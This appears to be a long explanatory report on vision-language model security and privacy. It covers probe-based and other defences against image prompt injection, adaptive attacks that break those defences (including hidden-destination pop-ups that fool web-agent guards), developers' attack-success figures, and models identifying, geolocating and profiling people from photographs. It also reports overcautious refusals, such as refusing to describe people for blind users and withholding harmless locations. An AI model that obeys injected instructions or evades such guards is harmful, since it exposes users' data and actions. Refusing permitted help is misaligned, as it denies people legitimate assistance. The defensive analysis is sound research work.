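Telling the model to ignore instructions in the picture made the attack more successful. Lu and colleagues suspect that this drew the model's attention to the injected text. Defensive training almost stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on clean pictures by nine percentage points.

For the steering method, they first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers in one of its layers). The probe had to tell whether the model was following the user or the injected instruction. In most layers it was right almost every time. If a is the list of activations, the probe computes a score

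s = w · a + b

where w and b are learned numbers, and a positive score means that the model is following the attacker. Steering moves the activations in the opposite direction:

a′ = a − α · w, with α = max(0, (s + τ) / ‖w‖²)

This choice of α moves a positive score to −τ, a set distance on the user's side. A score already at or below −τ stays the same. ARGUS uses a fixed, stronger push for the first token and this minimum push for the rest. Because several directions separate the two behaviours, Lu and colleagues also searched for a combination of them that did the least harm to the model's answers.

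Another probe switches the steering on only when it detects an injection, which is why accuracy on clean pictures did not fall. A final probe replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker. The attack success rate was 4.3% without this final check and 0.1% with it. The whole process added about three milliseconds per picture.

ARGUS needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it. The test was also narrow. The attacker always tried to make the model print a string, used one standard type of phrasing, and did not adapt the image to get past ARGUS. However, the training examples used different instructions from the test, so the probes had not simply memorised the attack.

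AVERT also works inside the model, but it targets optimised pixels. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that a forced answer depends on unusual signals in the picture and often hardly at all on the question. For each picture, AVERT finds the directions in which the model's values for the image tokens differ most from those for clean pictures. It then puts the answer through two checks:

- Does the answer become much less likely when AVERT removes those directions?
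- Does the answer stay likely when an unrelated question, such as the capital of France, replaces the user's?

If either check suggests an attack, the model answers again without the suspicious directions. On four open models, this lowered average attack success rates from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, and the models kept at least 96% of their usual performance, averaged over thirteen benchmarks. The attackers in these tests had the model's weights but did not know about the defence. An image designed to work only when the user raises a trigger topic might pass the check that uses an unrelated question, leaving AVERT to rely on the other check.

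### Checking the answer and the action

A jailbreak can hide a forbidden request in a picture, but the answer is usually in ordinary language. An output classifier checks that answer and blocks it if it is harmful, regardless of how the request was made. Azulay and colleagues tested a small text classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on answers to their visual cipher. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals, without access to the pictures.

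The same classifier would do little against most injections, because the text they produce is rarely harmful in itself. A user attempting a jailbreak may also ask for the answer in code.

Any check on answers also produces false alarms. On the data that Nguyen and colleagues used to develop AVERT, it flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of clean answers. If one answer in 1,000 resulted from a successful attack, AVERT would flag that one and about 52 clean ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. This is tolerable for AVERT because it only makes the model answer again, but a product that blocked every flagged answer would block about one clean answer in 20.

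For an agent, the proposed action often matters more than the text. A guard can compare each action with the user's request before the software carries it out. This catches an agent that tries to delete files when the user asked it to compare hotel prices, but it adds a check to every step and works only if the guard can tell what the action will do.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built a test around that weakness. On copies of ten websites, they placed pop-ups that made ordinary requests, such as signing in again after a session had expired. Each pop-up's button led to an attacker's page or downloaded a file, but the address appeared only in the page's code. The screenshots a guard inspects therefore show a normal request and a normal button.

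### Restricting tools and asking first

A restriction enforced by ordinary software doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An assistant with no way to send data out can't leak a user's emails, whatever instructions a picture contains. An application could also allow tools that send data out, but disable them once a stranger's picture has entered the conversation.

Restrictions may block a combination of actions that the user wants, such as having the assistant read an invoice and pay it. They also don't prevent false answers, such as a missed tumour.

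Asking the user for confirmation keeps the tools available, but it works best when the attacker's action looks strange. The pop-ups in the study by Zhang and colleagues prompt a click on "Continue" on a shopping site, and few people would object to that. A useful confirmation message would have to show where the button leads or which file it downloads. An application can find this in the page's code, even when the screenshot doesn't show it.

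### When the attacker knows the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of old attacks gives little indication of how it will do against someone trying to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to them. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

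All 12 defences were for text, but several resemble those for images. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, much like the notices around extracted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Ordinary attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. They also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

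Nasr and colleagues also broke a defence called MELON, which runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise. If the model makes the same tool call again, MELON treats it as a sign of injection. An attack that used no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time. One that used full knowledge of it did nothing suspicious during the summary run and succeeded 95% of the time. AVERT's check with an unrelated question rests on a similar idea, so it may have a similar weakness.

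On a selected set of cases, the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 people in a contest collectively succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they gave the attacks on detectors access to each detector's confidence score, but many real attackers have neither. Detectors can still stop careless attacks, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one part of a larger defence.

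Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on screen agents. Their attacker knew how each defence worked but not its weights, and could revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds. The defences included screenshot detectors, checks on actions and warnings in the prompt. Against agents that saw only screenshots, the attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across ten defence set-ups. For agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields, the average was 91.99% across 11 set-ups.

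These rates count an attack as successful only if the agent downloaded the file, pressed "Allow" on the attacker's page or typed something into a fake login form. Clicking the pop-up wasn't enough, and the attack failed if the defence raised an alarm first. Any text in the login form counted, so the rate doesn't show how often an attacker would have obtained a working password.

Chen and colleagues did not run this kind of test in their trial of seven defences. Their lowest attack success rates, between 3% and 6%, are about the same as the rates for text defences that Nasr and colleagues later raised above 90%. Image defences may be more robust than text defences, but the trial provides no evidence of this.

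### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

The success rate of a prompt-injection attack can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In published benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.5, the same attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, the success rate would be 38% within ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6%, which is fairly close to the first figure, and 63%, which is far below the second, so the attempts can't all have had the same independent chance.

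Simply splitting the cases into two groups fits much better. Suppose that 60% of the cases have a 7.8% chance of failure at every attempt and the other 40% have none. The average failure rate is still 4.7% for one attempt, but it rises to about 33% within ten attempts and about 60% within a hundred. The real cases surely vary more than that, but the risk is clearly concentrated in some of them, so repeated attempts soon cause failures in those cases and few in the rest.

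The same low rate per attempt can describe very different situations. In the browser post, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, down from 8.0% for the model alone. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the rate is the share of attacks encountered by the model that succeeded. A rate of 1% could mean that one attempt in 100 succeeded in every environment, so the attacker broke into all of them, or that every attempt succeeded in one environment out of 100 and none succeeded elsewhere. The post doesn't give the number of environments broken into, so readers can't tell which case is closer. Anthropic calls a rate of about 1% a meaningful risk.

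Which of the two rates matters more depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker who puts one picture on a popular website gets one attempt against each visiting agent, so the single-attempt rate gives a rough idea of how many agents the picture will affect. The share of cases in which the defence eventually fails is more relevant when an attacker targets one company's assistant and can keep trying.

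### Developers' figures by surface and safeguard

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives both rates for three surfaces: coding, computer use and browser use. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and 10 in the browser test. The models used extended thinking, Anthropic's term for writing out their reasoning before acting.

| Surface and model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Broken scenarios, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Broken scenarios, with safeguards |
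|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Coding, Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
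| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

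Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeed at almost the same rate per attempt in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%). In coding, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 13 scenarios. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 succeeded, all in one scenario. A developer could study that scenario and perhaps fix it, whereas the coding failures appear in a third of the scenarios tested.

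The safeguards also differed between tests. The coding and computer-use tests used probes that inspect incoming material for injections before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic used "auto mode", which combines such probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The browser results improved far more, but the tests also used different attacks and scenarios, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from the extra classifier.

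Small changes in the counts mean little. With the probes on, the number of broken coding scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11 while the rate per attempt fell slightly, which is more likely to be chance than evidence that the probes did harm. Even with no failures in 129 scenarios, the true share of similar scenarios that would fail could be as high as about 2.3% (the usual 95% upper limit, roughly 3 / 129).

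Reasoning before acting had no consistent effect on attack success. For Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, it lowered the attack success rate per attempt in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser the rate was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

Attack success rates from different tests can't be used to measure progress between models. The card's 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and the earlier browser post's 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 come from tests with different attackers and environments, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 was far weaker. The three tests in the table also differ in how well the attacks fitted the models. In the coding test, the attacker practised on earlier models and then transferred its attacks to the new ones. In the computer use test, it worked directly on the test cases.

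Anthropic compared developers using a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the UK and US government institutes for AI security, and other model developers. It contains 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
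| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

On a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in the result. The set-up did not obviously favour its models, since they ran without extra safeguards while the others ran as publicly offered, possibly with safeguards. But the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, so it measures how the models handle known attacks, not new ones designed for them.

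None of these figures measures image attacks separately. The computer-use test comes closest, because the agent works through a graphical screen. In the browser test, attacks reached the model through screenshots or the page's text, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two. Coding agents mostly read text, and the benchmark across developers mixes all these settings. A model could resist text injections very well and still be weak against image attacks, and none of these averages would show it. The tool-call tests by Chen and colleagues, in which the attacker could change only the image, measure that risk directly. So do the tests by Zhang and colleagues on agents that receive only screenshots.

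## Identifying people and places from photographs

Defences against jailbreaks and injections do little to protect people from being identified in photographs. If a passenger photographs a woman on a train and asks a chatbot who she is, the chatbot might recognise her face from its training data, read her name on a conference badge, or use a search tool to find other pictures of her. Even without naming her, it might work out which suburb is visible through the window, which could be all a stalker needs. Training a model not to recognise faces doesn't stop it from reading the badge, using the search tool or working out the location.

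### Recognising a face

A vision-language model learns to name faces much as it learns to name buildings. Its training data may contain many captioned photographs of the same politician, and training on them makes her name a likely next word when the model processes the vectors for her face. The model has little to learn from when a person has only a few captioned photographs online. A chatbot that doesn't look anything up is therefore far more likely to name a senator than an ordinary train passenger.

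Dedicated face-recognition software can handle private individuals because it compares pictures. It turns each face into a vector f and treats two pictures as showing the same person if the distance between their vectors is below a threshold t:

‖f₁ − f₂‖ < t

For the software to recognise someone new, the operator only has to add a photograph of them to the database. But large databases produce many false matches. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search through a billion faces returns about 1,000 wrong people.

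Before releasing GPT-4V in 2023, OpenAI tested whether it could name celebrities and politicians from a single picture, and whether it could find a person among several pictures using a reference photograph. The test pictures came from public collections of celebrities and members of the US Congress, and OpenAI used pictures of its employees to represent people who are not famous. After safety training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

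OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. The model scored 0% because it had almost stopped answering, and it may still have been able to recognise people. If so, a jailbreak could in principle bring out that ability.

AI companies have also published rules for their customers. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid facial-recognition databases built without people's consent. Anthropic has told developers that they may not use Claude to name people in images. Such rules are harder to enforce on open models, which people can run on their own computers.

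A limited web search found no independent test of whether current commercial chatbots refuse to name strangers from their faces. The closest evidence comes from *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalised assistants. It reports that GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a certain person was in a picture, even after it was given a labelled photograph of that person. The paper includes an explanation that attributes this answer to safety rules rather than poor vision, but the explanation appears to be the model's own, which is weak evidence of the cause.

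### Names written in or near the picture

A model can identify a person in a photograph without recognising their face, by reading a name on a badge, caption, signed certificate or football shirt. Less direct clues can also be enough, such as a shirt number together with the date of a match, if the model has information about the line-up.

Forbidding a chatbot to repeat any name that appears in a picture would make it much less useful, since it couldn't transcribe a business card or a seating plan. Relying on these names can also lead it to misidentify someone, since a caption may name the photographer, or the badge in the foreground may belong to somebody else.

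*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on their ability to connect such clues. It used 40 invented people, each with ten pictures and a written profile, so that a model could link names, faces and documents. One task was to connect private facts with the right person across several samples. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking succeeded in 88.9% of the English cases. Refusals counted as failures, so the model can't have refused often. The test measures whether a model can link a face to records it has been given, which is easier than naming a stranger from a photograph alone.

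### Smart glasses and face search

In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that identified strangers through Meta's smart glasses. The glasses streamed video to a computer, where a program picked out faces and sent each one to PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face on the web. A language model then read the pages containing those pictures and extracted a likely name. The program looked up the name in online people directories and sent details such as a home address to the wearer's phone.

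In I-XRAY, the face-search engine PimEyes matched the faces, a task chatbots are trained to refuse. The language model only had to read web pages and find the name they had in common, which looks like a harmless request. Making the model refuse every question about faces would therefore not stop a system like I-XRAY. Limits on face-search engines and people directories would do more to stop it.

The students presented their system as a warning and did not release the code. Their demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not how reliably. Errors at each step also compound. If the face search found the right person 60% of the time and the language model then extracted the right name 80% of the time, the system would be right in 48% of cases (0.6 × 0.8). In many of the others, it might give the user a different person's address.

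### What refusals cost blind users

OpenAI's compromise with Be My Eyes was to have the model describe people without naming them. Some blind testers also wanted descriptions of photographs of themselves. One wrote that it had been "incredible" to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died. OpenAI said it hoped to find a way to let blind people identify others "just like sighted people do".

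Letting chatbots identify people in photographs would help blind users do something sighted people do without asking permission, such as recognising a colleague across a room. But sighted people recognise only people they already know, whereas a chatbot with a large enough memory or a search tool could name people its user has never met. If only blind users were allowed this help, anyone could claim to be blind to get it.

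A narrower tool could compare faces only with photographs of friends who have agreed to be included. This would let a blind user recognize friends roughly as a sighted person does, without identifying strangers. But GPT-4V's refusals would have blocked this use too, because they also covered questions about whether two pictures showed the same person. GPT-4o's answer of "Unknown" in the MMPB example had the same effect.

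Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models refused to answer questions about people in photographs. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. GPT-4o-mini refused at most 1.6% for any group. In some of the refusals, the model simply said it could not describe the person, so a blind user of such a model would get fewer descriptions of some people than of others.

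### How a model works out a location

A photograph can reveal a place even if the file contains no coordinates. Sometimes one clue is enough, such as a street sign or a famous building. More often, the model has to combine clues that each fit many places. If the clues are independent, the probability of a place is proportional to

p(place) × p(clue 1 | place) × p(clue 2 | place) × …

Suppose a picture shows eucalyptus trees and a yellow line down the middle of the road, and that California, Portugal and Australia are equally likely at first. The percentages here are invented:

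| | Street photos with eucalyptus | Roads with a yellow centre line | Product | Probability after both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 82% |
| Portugal | 20% | 5% | 0.01 | 5% |
| Australia | 60% | 5% | 0.03 | 14% |

The trees alone favour Australia, but the road marking makes California the best guess. A VLM can make such a guess without doing this calculation explicitly, because it has learned from many pictures and texts which features occur together. A reasoning model can also list the clues and weigh them before it answers.

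Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, sorted the clues in three models' written reasoning when the models placed a photograph in the right metropolitan area. They found 102 types of clue in 596 answers. Among the most common were architecture, vegetation, lighting, licence plates, street signs and the design of rubbish bins. The written reasoning may leave out whatever actually led to the answer. Still, the variety of clues helps explain why blurring parts of a picture gave only limited protection in the same study, since other clues remained.

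### From the city to the street

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V usually couldn't locate a photograph more precisely than the city. After OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, people began posting examples of it finding much more exact locations. These posts showed that o3 could sometimes do this, but not how often it succeeded.

Luo and colleagues tested how well models could locate photographs, using 500 iPhone pictures they took in six parts of California. They staged many of the pictures to look like ordinary selfies and snapshots, some of them at private homes. The models received each picture with the question "Where is it?" and had to answer with an address. For comparison, 268 people with less than six months' experience of locating photographs did the same task and could search the internet.

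| | Photos answered | Median error, answered photos only | Within 564 metres, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 15.6% | 3.4 km | 4.9% |

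(The 564 metres come from California's privacy law, which treats a location within 1,850 feet as precise.)

GPT-4o had by far the lowest median error, but it gave an address for only 13% of the photographs, presumably the easier ones. The last column is fairer because it counts unanswered photographs as misses. By that measure, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about two and a half to three times as successful as the people.

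Models that left a photograph unanswered could often be prompted to give an address. When Luo and colleagues told GPT-4o to analyse the visual clues first, it gave an address for 73.8% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered, and it located 11.6% of these photographs to within 564 metres. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4 answered 94% of its previously unanswered photographs, but it located only 3.9% of them that precisely.

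Photographs at private homes were harder to locate than pictures of a person in a public place. On average, the share located to within 564 metres was 11.1 percentage points lower for homes, and another 2.8 points lower if the picture also showed an identifiable person. Reflections were harder still, with only 3.5% located to within that distance. Luo and colleagues included them because of a 2019 case in Japan, in which a stalker found the singer Ena Matsuoka from reflections in her eyes in photographs she had posted. He did this without a chatbot, so a determined person can already do what the models mostly could not.

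The median distances are also short partly because of where the photographs were taken. All the main test photographs came from a few large urban areas in one state, where naming the right city often puts a guess within a few tens of kilometres. The same models would probably make larger errors on photographs from all over the world.

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, used a wider range of pictures. They selected 1,200 photographs, most of them showing people, from existing public collections. They asked for the location outright, then asked a series of questions that narrowed it down from the country to the city and then to more precise locations. They counted vague answers and refusals as misses.

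| | Within 1 km, one question | Within 1 km, narrowing questions | Within 25 km, one question | Within 25 km, narrowing questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 25.4% | 39.3% | 41.7% |
| o3 | 25.0% | 30.7% | 37.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5 | 28.7% | 31.4% | 43.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.1% | 9.3% | 12.9% | 12.8% |

When asked a single question, o3 was no better than the older GPT-4o. It did better only when the questions guided it step by step, which suggests that the publicity around its release overstated the improvement. Some of these photographs may also have been in the models' training data, since the collections had been public for years.

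OpenAI's 2023 statement still holds for most photographs in these tests, because no model came within a kilometre on even a third of them. But someone who posts ten holiday pictures gives a stalker ten chances to locate them, and one precise answer may be enough. Neither study tested GPT-4V, so it is hard to say how much the models have improved since then.

### Newer models against expert players

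Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 models on locations from Google Street View. The models could turn the camera, zoom in and move along the road, as players do in the online game GeoGuessr. Forty-two of the locations came from the finals of the game's world championship. Researchers scored each guess with

S = 5000 · exp(−10d / 14,917)

where d is the error in kilometres. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best average, 4,352 points, which a constant error of 207 km would also earn. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. Picking the better guess favours the humans, and they could also use a map, but they had only one minute per round while the models had up to 40 steps.

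The best model here still lost to champions, but the models in the California study beat untrained people. The comparison with untrained people matters more for privacy, because a stalker is more likely to resemble them. The 207 km isn't comparable with the 4.4 km for GPT-5 in California, because the championship used difficult places all over the world. Street View images may also be harder to locate than personal photographs. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues found in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) that 25 models performed poorly on generic street-level pictures.

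In another part of the test, Mao and colleagues asked models to name a street, city, state or country. The five strongest models correctly named the country in 82% to 89% of cases and the street in 27% to 45%. Only 11 questions asked for a street, so each of these models got between three and five of them right.

### Zooming and searching the web

Zooming can recover text that becomes unreadable when a chatbot shrinks a picture. If an application reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,600, a street sign 60 pixels wide shrinks to 24 pixels, less than the width of one patch in GPT-6 Astra. A model with access to the original file can crop out the sign and view it at full resolution. Neither the California study nor *GeoGuesser Bench* measured the effect of zooming separately, so the size of that effect is unknown.

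A web search can turn a café's name into an address, but it doesn't always help a model locate a photograph. When Mao and colleagues gave 13 models a text search engine, seven scored higher on the championship locations, but only four did on 80 other locations. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, mainly because it stopped answering "I don't know". Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 42 championship rounds, which the researchers attribute to models using up their steps on searches.

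Searching with the picture itself may be more useful than searching with words. *GEO-Detective* (2026) describes an agent that combines visual reasoning with reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online. If someone has posted the same view with a place name, the agent may not need to interpret clues such as trees and road markings.

Seeing more of the surroundings didn't always help the models. Nine of the 13 scored higher on the championship locations when they couldn't move along the road, largely because they no longer ran out of steps. When the researchers removed the top or bottom half of every view, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%. Cropping a photograph before posting it may give little protection against the strongest models, although the models in this test could look around in every direction, which isn't possible with a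 single photograph.

### Why a ban on locating photographs would block useful answers

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that identifying where a photo was taken can help stalkers, discriminatory police and companies that sell location data. It also mentions investigative journalism as a beneficial use, and Grainge and colleagues add disaster response, navigation and geography teaching. A journalist checking whether a video shows the city named in its caption needs the same ability that a stalker would misuse, so a developer that trained its chatbot never to say where a picture was taken would prevent both uses.

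A ban on identifying where photographs were taken would also affect questions that don't mention location. A chatbot that names the Eiffel Tower in a holiday photograph reveals where the photographer was. A blind man who asks what the sign in front of him says may get a street name. The developer would have to block these answers or allow a large exception to the ban. Even if they were blocked, a stalker could ask about the language on a shop front, the trees along the road and the style of the houses, then combine the answers to work out the location himself.

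Yang, Mendes and colleagues propose that how precisely a model identifies a photograph's location should depend on what the photograph shows. They rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For each of 1,200 photographs, human annotators decided whether a model should withhold the location, give only the country or city, or name the exact place. They usually allowed the exact place for well-known landmarks and no location for pictures of children, political protests or illegal acts.

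| Answers to a direct question | More detail than appropriate | Less detail than appropriate | Right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to refusing every request, and it matched the annotators only slightly more often than GPT-5 did. It gave a location in 20.4% of the cases where the annotators wanted none, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5, but it often withheld harmless information. Some models also revealed more after repeated questions. On photographs that people had apparently not taken to show a place, o3 gave an exact location 34.7% of the time when asked once and 97.2% of the time after follow-up questions that narrowed down the location.

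Adding a privacy rule to the system prompt can reduce answers that give too much location detail but increase those that give too little. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on small open models in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*. With the rule, the share of Llama-3.2-11B's answers that gave too much detail fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, but the share that gave too little rose from 20.6% to 40.7%. Activation steering, which used the model's own activations to estimate the appropriate level of detail for each picture, worked better. It brought the two error rates to 28.0% and 17.7%, and raised the share of answers at the right level from the original 38.7% to 54.3%.

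Both studies assign one correct level of detail to each photograph, regardless of who is asking. That works for many landmarks and private homes, but less well for a protest. A police officer looking for the participants and a journalist checking a government's claim that the protest never happened may upload the same picture and ask the same question. A chatbot following the annotators' rule would refuse both, and even a more flexible rule could not distinguish between them from the image alone.

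## Inferring private traits and building profiles from photographs

A chatbot may infer from a photograph of a kitchen that the owner earns a good salary, has diabetes and lives with a small child, even if the photograph contains no face, name or street sign. This is attribute inference, the deduction of a fact about a person that the photograph does not directly show. It doesn't require naming or locating the person, although a long enough list of traits can make both possible.

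### Reading, inferring and stereotyping

A model that repeats the patient's name and medicine from a prescription label in a photograph is only reading. If the photograph shows an insulin pen, the model has to infer that somebody in the household uses insulin. A model that calls a woman diabetic because she looks overweight is applying a stereotype.

The line between an inference and a stereotype depends on how much the clue changes the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of households include someone who takes insulin, and that an insulin pen is visible in 10% of photographs of their kitchens but only 0.05% of photographs of other kitchens. A visible pen raises the chance that someone there takes insulin from 5% to 91%. Now suppose that 10% of households have a high income, and that an expensive coffee machine appears in 30% of photographs of their kitchens and 10% of photographs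 of other kitchens. The machine raises the chance of a high income from 10% to only 25%. The association is real, but a model that answers "high income" whenever it sees the machine is wrong about three out of four of these kitchens.

Details in a photograph can suggest many private traits. Appliances and the view from a window suggest income, a grab rail by the bath suggests poor health, clothing or a calendar of feast days suggests religion, and a car seat suggests a child. Even a strong clue can point to the wrong person. An insulin pen, for example, may belong to a flatmate. Models also use much weaker clues. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that inferred that a video-maker was a woman, partly because the camera moved slowly over stone railings and reflections in water, and that she was single, because no companion or family member appeared.

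Right and wrong guesses about a person in a photograph cause different kinds of harm. A correct guess that a woman is pregnant can reveal to her employer something she had chosen to keep private. A landlord might turn her down because a model wrongly guessed that she is poor, and she can't correct the mistake if he never mentions it. A more accurate model makes fewer such mistakes but exposes more people's private traits.

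### The 2024 study and its labels

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first systematic analysis of how well these models infer private traits from images. They collected pictures from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, and focused on pictures that didn't show the poster. In one example, GPT-4V inferred from a football team's logo on a dormitory wall that the occupant was in Wisconsin.

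The test covered 554 labels for eight attributes. GPT-4V agreed with 77.6% of them, and the best open model, CogAgent-VQA, with 66.4%. On pictures that showed no part of a person, GPT-4V agreed with 76.4%. It did best on sex (94.5%) and worst on income (46.3%). It scored 87.0% on place of residence, but naming the right country was enough to count as a match. When the label gave a city or state and the model had to match it, the rate was 58.4%.

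The labels were guesses. Tömekçe and colleagues looked at each picture, with web searches allowed, and wrote down what they could infer about the poster. They then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. A heading in the paper calls the remaining labels "confirmed", but a guess about salary, for example, would also remain if the poster had never mentioned her salary. If the annotators and the model both assume that a tidy kitchen belongs to a woman, the model's answer can count as correct even when the poster is a man.

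The annotators also recorded only the traits they thought they could infer reliably, and the models answered questions only about those traits. The 77.6% figure therefore applies to pictures that a person had already found revealing, and it would probably be lower for a random holiday photo.

The comparison of time and cost depends less on the labels. Manual annotation took about 40 hours, or $1,400 at the researchers' pay rate, while GPT-4V processed the whole set in five minutes for $12. People who felt safe because studying photos of their homes took so much time have lost some of that protection.

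### Everyday videos, and the comparison with people

Zhang and colleagues collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online, and tested how well models could infer seven traits of the people who made the videos. Sixty volunteers, with an average age of 23, guessed the same traits for a sample of the videos. Zhang and colleagues call the models' abilities "superhuman".

That word depends on the paper's accuracy figures, which exclude cases where a model answered "unknown". The most striking comparison is for occupation, where GPT-4o-mini scored 76.9% and the volunteers 29.9%. But GPT-4o-mini gave an answer in only 3.5% of cases, while the volunteers answered every time. The 76.9% is also missing from the paper's main results, where the highest figure for occupation is 68.3%.

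Multiplying each model's accuracy by the share of cases it answered gives a comparison that counts "unknown" as a miss:

| Trait | Best model, answered cases only | Best model, all cases | Volunteers, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 88.3% | 61.8% | 67.1% |
| Age | 72.8% | 48.0% | 55.7% |
| Education | 57.2% | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Marital status | 88.3% | 25.0% | 47.6% |
| Income | 58.1% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
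| Place of residence | 45.1% | 27.7% | 20.9% |
| Occupation | 68.3% | 31.9% | 29.9% |

By this count, the volunteers were more accurate on three traits and the best model on four, mostly by small margins. Picking the best of 13 model set-ups for each trait also favours the models. The comparison is rough because the volunteers judged only about 100 of the videos. The figure for place of residence assumes that the volunteers' published accuracy, like the models', excludes unanswered cases.

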